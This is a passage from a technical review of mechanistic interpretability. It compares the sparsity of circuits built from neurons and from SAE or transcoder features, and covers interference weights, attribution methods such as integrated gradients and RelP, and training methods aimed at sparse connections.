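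Causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from raw data such as images, has a rigorous version of this argument. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, illustrate it with a scene that contains a tree, a robot and a ball. A learner sees only the images and the commands someone sends to the robot's wheels, and has to work out that the scene has three positions and how they affect one another. In their model, the image at time $t$ is

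$$x^t = f(z^t) + n^t,$$

where $z^t$ holds the hidden factors (here the three positions), $f$ turns them into an image, and $n^t$ is noise. One graph shows which factors affect which factors at the next step, and another shows which factors each action affects.

Data alone can't always identify the factors. In a small version of one of their examples, two factors follow

$$z^t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} z^{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} a^{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

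where $a$ is the action and the noise is equally strong in every direction. Each factor affects both factors at the next step, and the action affects only the first, which makes five edges. Now replace the two factors with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. At each step, 0.8 of the sum and 0.2 of the difference carry over, and neither affects the other. The action affects both, so this graph has four edges. The two versions predict exactly the same observations.

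If the first version is correct, counting only the action's edges selects the right factors, but counting all the edges selects the wrong ones. With $d$ factors that all affect one another, the first version has $d^2 + 1$ edges in total and the second typically has $2d$, so the wrong version can have far fewer edges.

The theorems exclude such cases by making several assumptions. There are no more factors than observed dimensions, and $f$ is smooth and reversible, so the factors can be recovered from a noiseless image. Factors don't affect each other within a time step. Their influence on later factors, or the influence of the actions, has to vary enough from one situation to another. In the example, one factor's influence on the next is the same constant everywhere. The learned model also has to fit the distribution of observations perfectly, and its graph can't have more edges than the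 true one.

Under these assumptions, the learned graph matches the true graph except for the order of its nodes. The factors may still be partly mixed, and the graph determines which ones. Suppose the learner uses only the sparsity of the action's edges, and the action affects only the robot. If the learned model spread the robot's position over two variables, the action would have edges to both, one more than in the true graph. The robot therefore gets its own variable, while the other two learned variables may mix all three positions.

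The edges between time steps can separate the rest. Suppose each object's position depends on its own past, the tree affects the robot and the ball, and the robot affects the ball. The learner can then recover all three positions. If the ball also affects the robot, because the robot follows it, their positions may stay mixed. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) introduced this kind of partial guarantee because the earlier theory covered only graphs that allow full recovery.

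One could apply these results to a trained network by treating its layers as time steps, but several of the assumptions then look doubtful. Superposition violates the limit on the number of factors. The theorems also require that each factor could take any real value regardless of what came before, whereas a layer computes a single value from its input, and most features are zero most of the time. Nobody knows how many edges the true graph of a language model has, so nobody can check that a learned graph has no more. Another assumption is that there is one true set of factors, which doesn't exist in Bushnaq's example. The theorems prove that sparsity can identify the right variables in some systems, but they probably don't cover language models.

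### Variable choice outside neural networks

Philosophers of science have also asked what makes one set of causal variables better than another. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* retells a common example about cholesterol and heart disease. Some diet studies find that raising cholesterol increases heart disease, and others find the opposite. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which is harmful in this example, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL raises the total as much as one that adds 20 units of HDL, but it has the opposite effect on heart disease.

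The graph with total cholesterol has one edge and the graph with LDL and HDL has two, so here the sparser graph is worse. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) cites James Woodward and other philosophers for the general point that some choices of variables lead to less informative or even false causal claims. It adds that such variables can also mislead the standard algorithms for finding causal graphs.

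The usual remedy is to require that interventions on a variable be well defined. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. "Raise total cholesterol by 20" is not well defined, because the effect depends on how one raises it. A node that merges size and furriness into one number has the same problem, because raising it by 1 doesn't specify which attribute to change.

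Philosophers who define causes in terms of interventions count having few causal relations as one merit among several. They also favor variables that one can set independently and whose effects hold across many circumstances. These standards depend on the aim of the inquiry, but they aren't subjective, because once the aim is to explain causes, facts about the system determine which variables serve it.

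### How bad nodes can get a low count

Minimizing only the number of edges can produce useless nodes. For example, merging everything into one node removes all the edges. Merging loses this advantage if the criterion also counts the weights and products inside the nodes and edges.

A lookup table, with one node for each possible input, is harder to rule out. To add two numbers from 0 to 99, it needs 10,000 nodes, each with an edge to the right answer. Each per-input graph then has only one edge, and the table is perfectly faithful on these inputs. Counting edges across all inputs gives 10,000, and testing the table on larger numbers shows that it contains no rule for addition.

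A sparsity penalty can produce a partial lookup table without anyone intending it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. The layer does this with two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder learned an extra node that was active on $p$ and produced the whole output for it, although the layer does not treat $p$ differently from any other input. This node is useful because it replaces three active nodes with one. Whether such nodes formed depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

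Edge counts are less misleading than activation counts here. The three ordinary nodes each read one coordinate and write one, so together they have six edges. The extra node reads three and writes three, so it also has six. Adding it therefore leaves the number of edges in the per-input graph for $p$ unchanged but adds six to the global graph, because other inputs still need the ordinary nodes.

Olah found that adding a constraint on the Jacobian, the matrix showing how each output responds to a small change in each input, largely fixed the problem. At $p$, each of the layer's three outputs responds only to the corresponding input, but with the memorizing node, each responds to all three inputs. Penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians removed this node, though some of the remaining ones were slightly distorted. Olah thinks the match shouldn't be perfect in a real model, because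 superposition blurs the model's own Jacobian.

A circuit can also look sparse because a node's definition hides the computation. For example, a researcher could define a node as "the answer to the addition problem" and use an elaborate encoder to calculate it from the activations. The node would need only one edge to the output, but the encoder would be doing the addition. Similarly, the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues could make a random network appear to run any algorithm. One safeguard is to restrict encoders to a linear reading followed by a threshold. Another is to count the edges into each node as well as those out of it, because a node that already holds the final answer usually has many inputs.

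Another objection is that good variables may not be sparse. In a hypothetical model that draws animals, the early layers turn the request into 50 numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and the later layers draw from those numbers. Someone could make the model draw a unicorn by setting the numbers appropriately, even if its training data contained no unicorns. The model uses all 50 numbers on every input, and they are useful because they combine freely. Temperature and volume are good variables for describing a gas for the same reason. An SAE trained on the model's layers might instead find a separate direction for each animal.

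One reply is that a language model can do a huge number of tasks but does only a few at a time. Variables for drawing animals and variables for Latin grammar rarely matter on the same input, so the model as a whole can be sparse even if each group is dense internally. A dictionary of limited size may also have to learn the 50 attributes because it has no room for 1,000 animals alongside all its other variables.

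The objection is much stronger against sparse activations than against sparse circuits. A graph with 50 variables that are always active can have very few edges if each later step depends on only one or two of them. But if 50 drawing steps each depend on all 50 variables, the graph has 2,500 edges, and there may be no sparser correct graph. The safeguards above don't help in that case, and a researcher who insisted on a sparse graph would have to accept lower faithfulness or worse nodes.

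### Interference weights

Even the right nodes can have a dense global graph. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show why with a network that copies its input through a narrow middle layer:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The network has 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time, and a middle layer with 20 dimensions. The ideal graph has 100 edges, one from each feature to its own copy. But the network's actual connections are the 10,000 entries of $U = W^{\top}W$, which can't equal the 100-by-100 identity matrix because its rank is at most 20.

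The rank of $U$ sets a minimum size for its unwanted entries. Suppose each of the 100 features copies itself with a weight of 1, so that the diagonal of $U$ sums to 100. Because $U$ has a rank of at most 20, the squares of all its entries sum to at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The diagonal accounts for 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries. Their root mean square is therefore at least 0.20, however well the features are arranged. These entries are interference weights. They do nothing useful, and the ReLU mostly filters out their effects.

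Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between the actual weight and the one the network would have if it had room for every feature. The second is any weight whose removal doesn't increase the loss. When they trained the same toy network from two random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

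In that network, a threshold on the size of the weights would remove much of the interference. But in real models, useful weights and interference weights are similar in size. The researchers reproduced this in a second toy network by compressing a more complicated set of connections between 128 features into 16 dimensions. Removing each weight in turn would test directly whether it is useful, but this isn't feasible for large models, since a dictionary with 10 million features has $10^{14}$ pairs. The researchers also compared methods that need less compute, such as measuring how often a weight has an effect or how large its average effect is. Some missed many useful weights but still kept most of the total reduction in loss. The results are preliminary.

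It is also unclear whether researchers should ignore interference weights. These weights are real connections, and they may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than the useful weights for questions about a model's alignment.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to filter interference weights out of a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Their nodes were the model's tokens, text positions and output logits, plus 4,096 transcoder features in place of the MLP's neurons. Writing out every connection between these nodes gave 331 million virtual weights.

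One of them connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest weight of its kind from "IN", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. To find such cases, the researchers measured a weight's helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. They also used a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions in either direction. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

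$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that token. A large weight scores low if its source is rarely active, or if the token is almost never plausible when the source is active.

Weight size was an unreliable guide. The largest weights were helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but they pointed to Arabic script for a feature that responds to the ends of French words. Effectiveness was a better guide. Removing the least effective 70 percent of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

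The remaining graph was still very dense. The researchers measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights and estimated what share of the weights they would have to keep.

| Weights to keep | Share of all weights | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All that help on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |

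Even the last row has almost three times as many weights as the original model has parameters. The estimates also treat each weight separately, although removing many at once may have a different effect. As in the example with two matrices, the result depends heavily on the choice of cutoff, which here changes the size of the graph by a factor of 20.

Turner and colleagues conclude that better filters won't help much and that the graph needs better nodes. For example, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, nodes for those groups could replace many separate edges between tokens. This is plausible, but some of the density may come from the task. The model has to learn which tokens tend to follow which, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has almost 17 million ordered pairs. A dense graph therefore shows that the nodes are wrong only if another set of nodes gives a sparser graph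 of the same model at the same faithfulness.

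## Neurons against learned features: measured circuit sizes

Researchers have compared circuits made of a model's own neurons with circuits made of SAE features on the same grammar tasks. A 2024 comparison found that the feature circuits were far smaller. In 2026, a second team changed which numbers count as neurons and how to rank them, and found that the two kinds of circuit were about equally small.

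### Faithfulness and completeness

Both teams used two scores. One is faithfulness, the share of the behavior that survives when only the circuit works, which should be close to 1. The other, completeness, uses the same formula with the rest of the model, $M \setminus C$, in place of the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Despite its name, this score should be close to 0.

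The second score, completeness, shows when a circuit leaves out a backup. Suppose two nodes each detect a plural subject, and either one is enough to make the model choose "are". A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because the other node still works when the first is ablated. Completeness falls to 0 only when the circuit includes both nodes.

Both scores depend on the size of the circuit, so researchers plot them as curves. They estimate each node's influence on the output, keep the $k$ nodes with the highest estimates, compute both scores on new sentences, and repeat for many values of $k$. With a better set of nodes, faithfulness approaches 1 and completeness approaches 0 at a smaller $k$. A curve can look bad either because the set of nodes is poor or because the ranking missed the important nodes in it.

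### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues introduced circuits made of SAE features, which they call sparse feature circuits. They tested them on four kinds of subject-verb agreement:

- simple: "The parents" (is or are)
- within a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers" (likes or like)
- across a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like" (do or does)
- across a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars" (has or have)

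The sentences came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The nodes were SAE features and error nodes from the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of two models.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 of these nodes explained most of the behavior, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the numbers were about 500 and 50,000. The gap in completeness was similar. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the models' ability to do the task, but getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

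Error nodes make this comparison less clear, because each one is a whole vector but counts as a single node. Even a small error could greatly affect the model's predictions. One SAE trained on Pythia's residual stream explained 96 percent of the variance, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.58 nats.

The researchers also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The circuits they annotated by hand were less faithful than one might expect from the curves. For agreement across a relative clause, they chose circuits with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21.

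The most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinear function acts on it.

### Where to read the neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with a narrower definition. Like most current models, Llama has gated MLPs, which work in two steps:

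$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x, \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}h$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, equal to $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The entries of $h$ are the MLP's neurons. Unlike the neurons, the coordinates of the output $y$ are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, because the MLP adds $y$ directly to the stream.

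This affects the count even for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 and its output vector is $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so it adds $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ to the stream. A graph that uses the entries of $h$ needs one node for this contribution, while a graph that uses the coordinates of $y$ needs four. In a large model, the output vector has thousands of entries.

With the same ranking method, the circuits made from $h$ were about 100 times smaller than those made from $y$. The influence estimates for $h$ also varied more and had more extreme values, so a few top nodes accounted for more of the effect. The top coordinates of $y$ were mostly in the last two layers, while the top neurons were spread more evenly through the network.

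Arora and colleagues found the same factor of about 100 in Gemma 2 2B, which is as large as the gap between 50,000 neurons and 500 features in the earlier study of this model. The two factors aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier neuron circuits also included coordinates from attention and the residual stream. Still, much of that gap probably came from where the researchers read the neurons.

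### Integrated gradients and RelP

In Llama, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they ranked the nodes.

Both teams had started with integrated gradients. Let $v(x)$ be a node's value on the original sentence and $v(x')$ its value on the partner sentence. The method moves the node gradually from one value to the other and averages the gradient of the output measure along the way:

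$$\text{IG}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\Big|_{v \,=\, v(x') + \alpha (v(x) - v(x'))}\, d\alpha$$

Averaging the gradient matters when a node's effect levels off. Suppose the output is $\min(v, 1)$, where $v$ is the node's value, and $v$ is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. Swapping the values changes the output by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so an estimate from that point alone gives the node no influence. The gradient is 1 for half of the path between the two values and 0 for the other half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference in $v$ gives the correct change in output, $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

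Approximating the integral with ten gradients takes ten backward runs, and the estimates can still be noisy in deep models.

The alternative is relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed at the same time as Arora and colleagues. It needs only one backward run, through a simplified copy of the model. For each input, the version for Llama makes four changes:

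1. It fixes the number by which RMSNorm divides the stream.
2. It fixes the attention patterns.
3. It treats $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ as $z$ times a constant, by fixing $\sigma(z)$.
4. It halves the gradient through the product in each gated MLP.

Transcoder graphs already use the first two changes. The third helps where the nonlinear function is flat. At $z = -1.28$, SiLU has a gradient of about zero, so a plain gradient gives no credit to anything that feeds into $z$, even though SiLU's value there is $-0.28$. With $\sigma(z)$ fixed at 0.22, the inputs receive credit for all of that value.

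The fourth change halves the gradients through each product to prevent double counting. If the two factors are 3 and 2, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 both times, for a total of 12, twice the actual product. Halving the gradients gives 3 and 3, which add up to the correct 6. Without this rule, every gated MLP on a path would double the estimate, so a path through ten of them would be overestimated by a factor of 1,024.

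The node's score is then

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}$$

Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to rank the nodes. They measured faithfulness and completeness by ablating nodes in the original model, so a poor ranking can make a set of nodes look worse than it is, but not better. Each measured circuit size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit with the same faithfulness. This applies to both neurons and SAE features, though RelP improved the circuits of MLP-output SAEs only slightly and those of residual-stream SAEs not at all.

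Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the measured effects of swapping activations, on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for a plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation less for attention outputs. A plain gradient can do as well as RelP when the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. In that setting, both methods had an average error of 0.08 for Llama on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

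Better ranking alone did not make neuron circuits small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to rank neurons on the agreement tasks in Pythia-70M, with circuits modeled on those of Marks and colleagues, and still needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half the behavior.

### Circuits with about 200 neurons

With both changes, about 200 MLP neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on Llama 3.1 8B, matching SAE features from the MLP outputs.

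| Model | Nodes | Ranking | Circuit size | Behavior explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAE features and error nodes | Integrated gradients | about 100 | most |
| Pythia-70M | Coordinates of hidden vectors | Integrated gradients | about 1,500 | half |
| Pythia-70M | Coordinates of hidden vectors | RelP | about 1,500 | half |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE features and error nodes | Integrated gradients | about 500 | most |
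| Gemma 2 2B | Coordinates of hidden vectors | Integrated gradients | about 50,000 | half |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | RelP | about 200 | nearly all |

MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits when the ranking used no partner sentences, and when ablation set nodes to zero instead of their average values. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons were competitive with SAE features. Using an SAE with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 in the 2B model made little difference.

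Another comparison was less favorable to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built per-input graphs with the same number of active nodes per token and measured how much of the influence on the output passed through those nodes rather than through error nodes. With 10 to 100 active nodes, one family of transcoders did better than neurons, while another did not. The result therefore also depends on the choice of learned dictionary.

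The choice of ablation can also change the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested a known GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John. The circuit's faithfulness changed when the researchers ablated edges instead of nodes. It was lower when they replaced nodes outside the circuit with values from other prompts instead of averages, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average. Adversarial ablation is a stricter test because it looks for the most damaging way to ablate the outside nodes.

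### What the agreement tasks leave out

All the sentences in each agreement task follow one template, which makes small circuits easier to find. The researchers computed a separate average for each token position, so an ablated node still carries whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply what differs between the sentences and affects the output measure, which is essentially whether the subject is singular or plural. Setting nodes to zero removes this help, and neurons reassuringly still did well in that test, although it used the same templated sentences.

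The 200 nodes are also only part of the mechanism, because they are all MLP neurons and the count leaves out the attention heads. In "The secretaries near the cars", the heads have to carry the grammatical number of "secretaries" to the last word.

A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, or at least 100 edges into each neuron on average. Their study shows that neurons and SAE features are about equally sparse by node count, but they didn't measure edges for SAE features, so it's unclear how the two compare by edge count.

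### From Dallas to Austin

In the second half of the study, the researchers tested whether neuron circuits make sense to a reader. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic had earlier traced the same kind of question in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder.

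For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically written descriptions to select 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those Anthropic found in a different model with a different kind of node.

Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fit the labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

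The groups clearly have the effects their names suggest, but the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. They had already removed 12 other neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Those 12 may not be specific to capitals, but they were part of the traced circuit.

*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, automates the grouping and labeling. It groups neurons that respond to the same earlier words and push the output in the same direction. On the capitals task, the automatic labels predicted which words influenced a group about as well as human labels did, and predicted the group's effect on the output better, with average correlations of 0.81 and 0.65. Grouping makes the circuits easier to read, but the groups are new variables, and a researcher still has to choose their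 number.

### Does each neuron have one meaning?

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the view that circuits of raw neurons are dense and hard to read because neurons are polysemantic. The results on Llama contradict the claim about density, at least for node counts, but they don't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

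Arora and colleagues' experiments on addition suggest that many neuron descriptions leave out what the neurons do in a particular task. They gave the model 10,000 problems and looked for neurons that influenced the answer only when the sum ended in a particular digit. One neuron in layer 28 did this almost perfectly for sums ending in 7. Its description, based on ordinary text, mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in passages about American presidents. A neuron in layer 21 that distinguishes sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists. These descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text, but a researcher couldn't learn from them what the neurons do in addition.

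A small circuit can hide this problem. If a neuron takes part in circuits for both dates and addition, it counts as one node in each, and each circuit looks sparse. We can see that the neuron has two roles only by comparing circuits across tasks.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the question more directly by measuring how well the texts that activate one node can be told apart from other texts. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate nodes. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on texts from the highest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from a neuron's whole range of activations.

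They also looked for nodes that respond to 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best neurons detected the phrases with an average AUC of 0.988, but almost none of them responded most strongly to text containing their phrase, compared with 75.6 percent of the chosen transcoder features. Some concepts therefore have a node in the transcoder but no neuron of their own.

The same study helps explain why neurons and learned features often give similar circuits. Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in what they read and write. In several models, these features made up more than half of all feature activations in late layers. They were also the most reproducible. Two transcoders trained with a million features each shared only about 22,000 features, and about half of the shared features matched neurons.

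The other features may still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combines small groups of neurons into features that respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. If it doesn't, the features make the graph easier to read but aren't the model's own variables.

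Marks and colleagues found some practical evidence for learned features. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the features that looked irrelevant to the profession. In Pythia, accuracy on balanced data rose from 62 to 88 percent. They couldn't do the same with neurons because they couldn't interpret the neurons. Even when they used labeled data to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 76 percent. But the experiment used the broad definition of a neuron, and none of the studies described here repeated it with the narrower one.

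### A negative result in GPT-2 small

Feature circuits can be hard to read too. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell describes trying to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small with the method of Marks and colleagues. For each of five prompts, Udell took the SAE feature with the largest estimated effect at the last token and checked which words it promoted.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | Words the top feature promoted |
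|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | closing parenthesis, 82% | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan, 81% | last names of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again, 95% | capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question, 6% | question |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello, 9% | computer code |

Udell counts only the parenthesis and "question" features as correct. Even for those two, the graph did not explain the prediction. The strongest edges into them came from features with no clear meaning and from a feature for casual exclamations, and some of these features fed into both. Udell argues that if the last node before the output makes no sense, the rest of the graph can't explain the prediction either.

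Five prompts is a small sample, and a single feature need not explain a prediction that depends on several. The basketball feature seems partly right. But the examples show that a method can return a graph of supposedly interpretable features without giving a reader any reason for the model's answer, and faithfulness scores don't test for this.

Udell concludes that SAEs trained on one location at a time can't be combined into a full explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably needed. The evidence for that is weaker. The capitals circuit in Llama has groups much like those from a cross-layer transcoder, even though its nodes are ordinary neurons. Udell's ranking of features may also be wrong, because it multiplies each feature's activation by a plain gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found this kind of estimate unreliable in the residual stream and for MLP outputs, so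 the top feature in Udell's graphs may not have had the most influence.

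## Training dictionaries and networks to have few connections

Four methods aim directly for sparse edges, which the training behind MLP neurons and ordinary SAE features does not reward. Three leave the network unchanged and look for better variables, while the fourth, weight-sparse training, produces a new network whose neurons have few connections.

| Method | What it adjusts | Edges it tries to reduce | Absent edges |
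|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | The axes that describe each layer | Edges between adjacent layers, averaged over all inputs | Weak, removed by a cutoff |
| Jacobian SAEs | Two dictionaries, before and after one MLP | Edges between the entries active on each input | Close to zero |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Dictionaries for all layers, and a mask | Virtual weights, which are the same for every input | Exactly zero |
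| Weight-sparse transformers | The network | The network's own weights | Exactly zero |

### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A linear change of coordinates could then give every feature its own axis, and the paper's method looks for these axes in two steps.

The first step is a principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The method drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest so that the activations vary equally along each.

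The second step measures how the next layer responds. For each input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian between the two layers, so that $J_{ij}(x)$ shows how much feature $i$ of the next layer changes with a small change along direction $j$ of this one. The method stacks the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and takes its right singular vectors as the new axes. These are the eigenvectors of

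$$\sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)$$

The first axis is the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive over the whole dataset. Each later axis is chosen the same way from the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. Each layer's axes depend on the next layer's, so the procedure starts at the output and works backward.

This step removes directions that the network doesn't use. Suppose one direction accounts for most of a layer's variance, but no later layer uses it. Principal component analysis would rank it first, but this step drops it because the next layer's sensitivity to it is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues also expected the new axes to make the edges sparse, though they had no proof of this for a whole dataset.

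To test sparsity, they estimated the strength of every edge with integrated gradients and removed the weakest edges until performance fell below a set level. The table compares the number of remaining edges with the number for principal components alone.

| Network | Edges needed with the Local Interaction Basis |
|---|---|
| Modular addition, attention layer | Fewer in all 5 training runs |
| Modular addition, MLP | Fewer in 3 runs, more in 2 |
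| Small image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Fewer in every layer of all 5 runs |
| TinyStories-1M | Fewer in the attention and MLP layers |
| GPT-2 small | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results |

The image classifier gave the clearest success. With 25 edges between each pair of layers, its accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, a single direction accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. The researchers checked this interpretation by setting that direction to its average value for the correct group, which raised the classifier's accuracy on all ten classes from 47.6 to 54.6 percent.

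In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95 percent of the edges with either set of axes before the loss rose by 0.1. This still left many edges, since even 5 percent of the possible edges between two layers with 768 nodes each is about 29,000. The first four axes mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and a random sample of the others was hard to interpret. In its summary of the work, Apollo Research, the AI safety organization where the team developed the method, calls this mostly a negative result.

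Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failure to the assumption that features don't outnumber dimensions. This is plausible, since no set of 50 axes could include 1,000 animals. But the method can also fail when there are enough dimensions. In the version with four animals, suppose one circuit reads size, along $(1, 0)$, another reads the bear, along $(0.8, 0.6)$, and both are equally sensitive on average. The most sensitive direction lies halfway between them, at $(0.95, 0.32)$, and the second axis is perpendicular to it. Each circuit then has two edges, for a total of four, whereas using size and furriness as axes would give three.

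The method drops some directions but otherwise only redescribes the network, so any sparsity it finds was already there. The dense edges in GPT-2 show that these axes are a poor choice, but the model may still have a sparse description.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Dictionaries can have more entries than dimensions, which removes the first limitation. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two SAEs together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP and one on its output $y$. They added a penalty on the edges between the two:

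$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z^{y}_i}{\partial z^{x}_j}$$

Here $z^x$ and $z^y$ hold the entries of the two SAEs, $k$ is the number of active entries in each, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is taken along the path from an input entry through its decoder direction, the MLP and the other SAE's encoder.

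The penalty favors a few strong edges over many weak ones. If an output entry depends on a single input entry with weight 1, it adds 1 to the sum. If the same dependence is spread over two perpendicular directions with weights of 0.71 each, it adds 1.42. Training keeps every decoder direction at length 1 so that the SAEs can't lower the penalty by rescaling their entries.

Computing the whole Jacobian would be impractical. With 32,000 entries in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion elements. But only $k$ entries of each SAE are active on a token, and changing an inactive one has no effect in this setup, so at most $k^2$ elements can differ from zero. With $k = 32$, that leaves 1,024 per token. These have a simple formula:

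$$J_{\text{active}} = \left(W^{y}_{\text{enc}}W_2\right)\,\text{diag}\left(\phi'(h)\right)\,\left(W_1 W^{x}_{\text{dec}}\right)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's input and output weights, $h$ contains the inputs to its neurons' nonlinear function $\phi$, and the SAE matrices include only the active entries. Training a pair of these SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, versus 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

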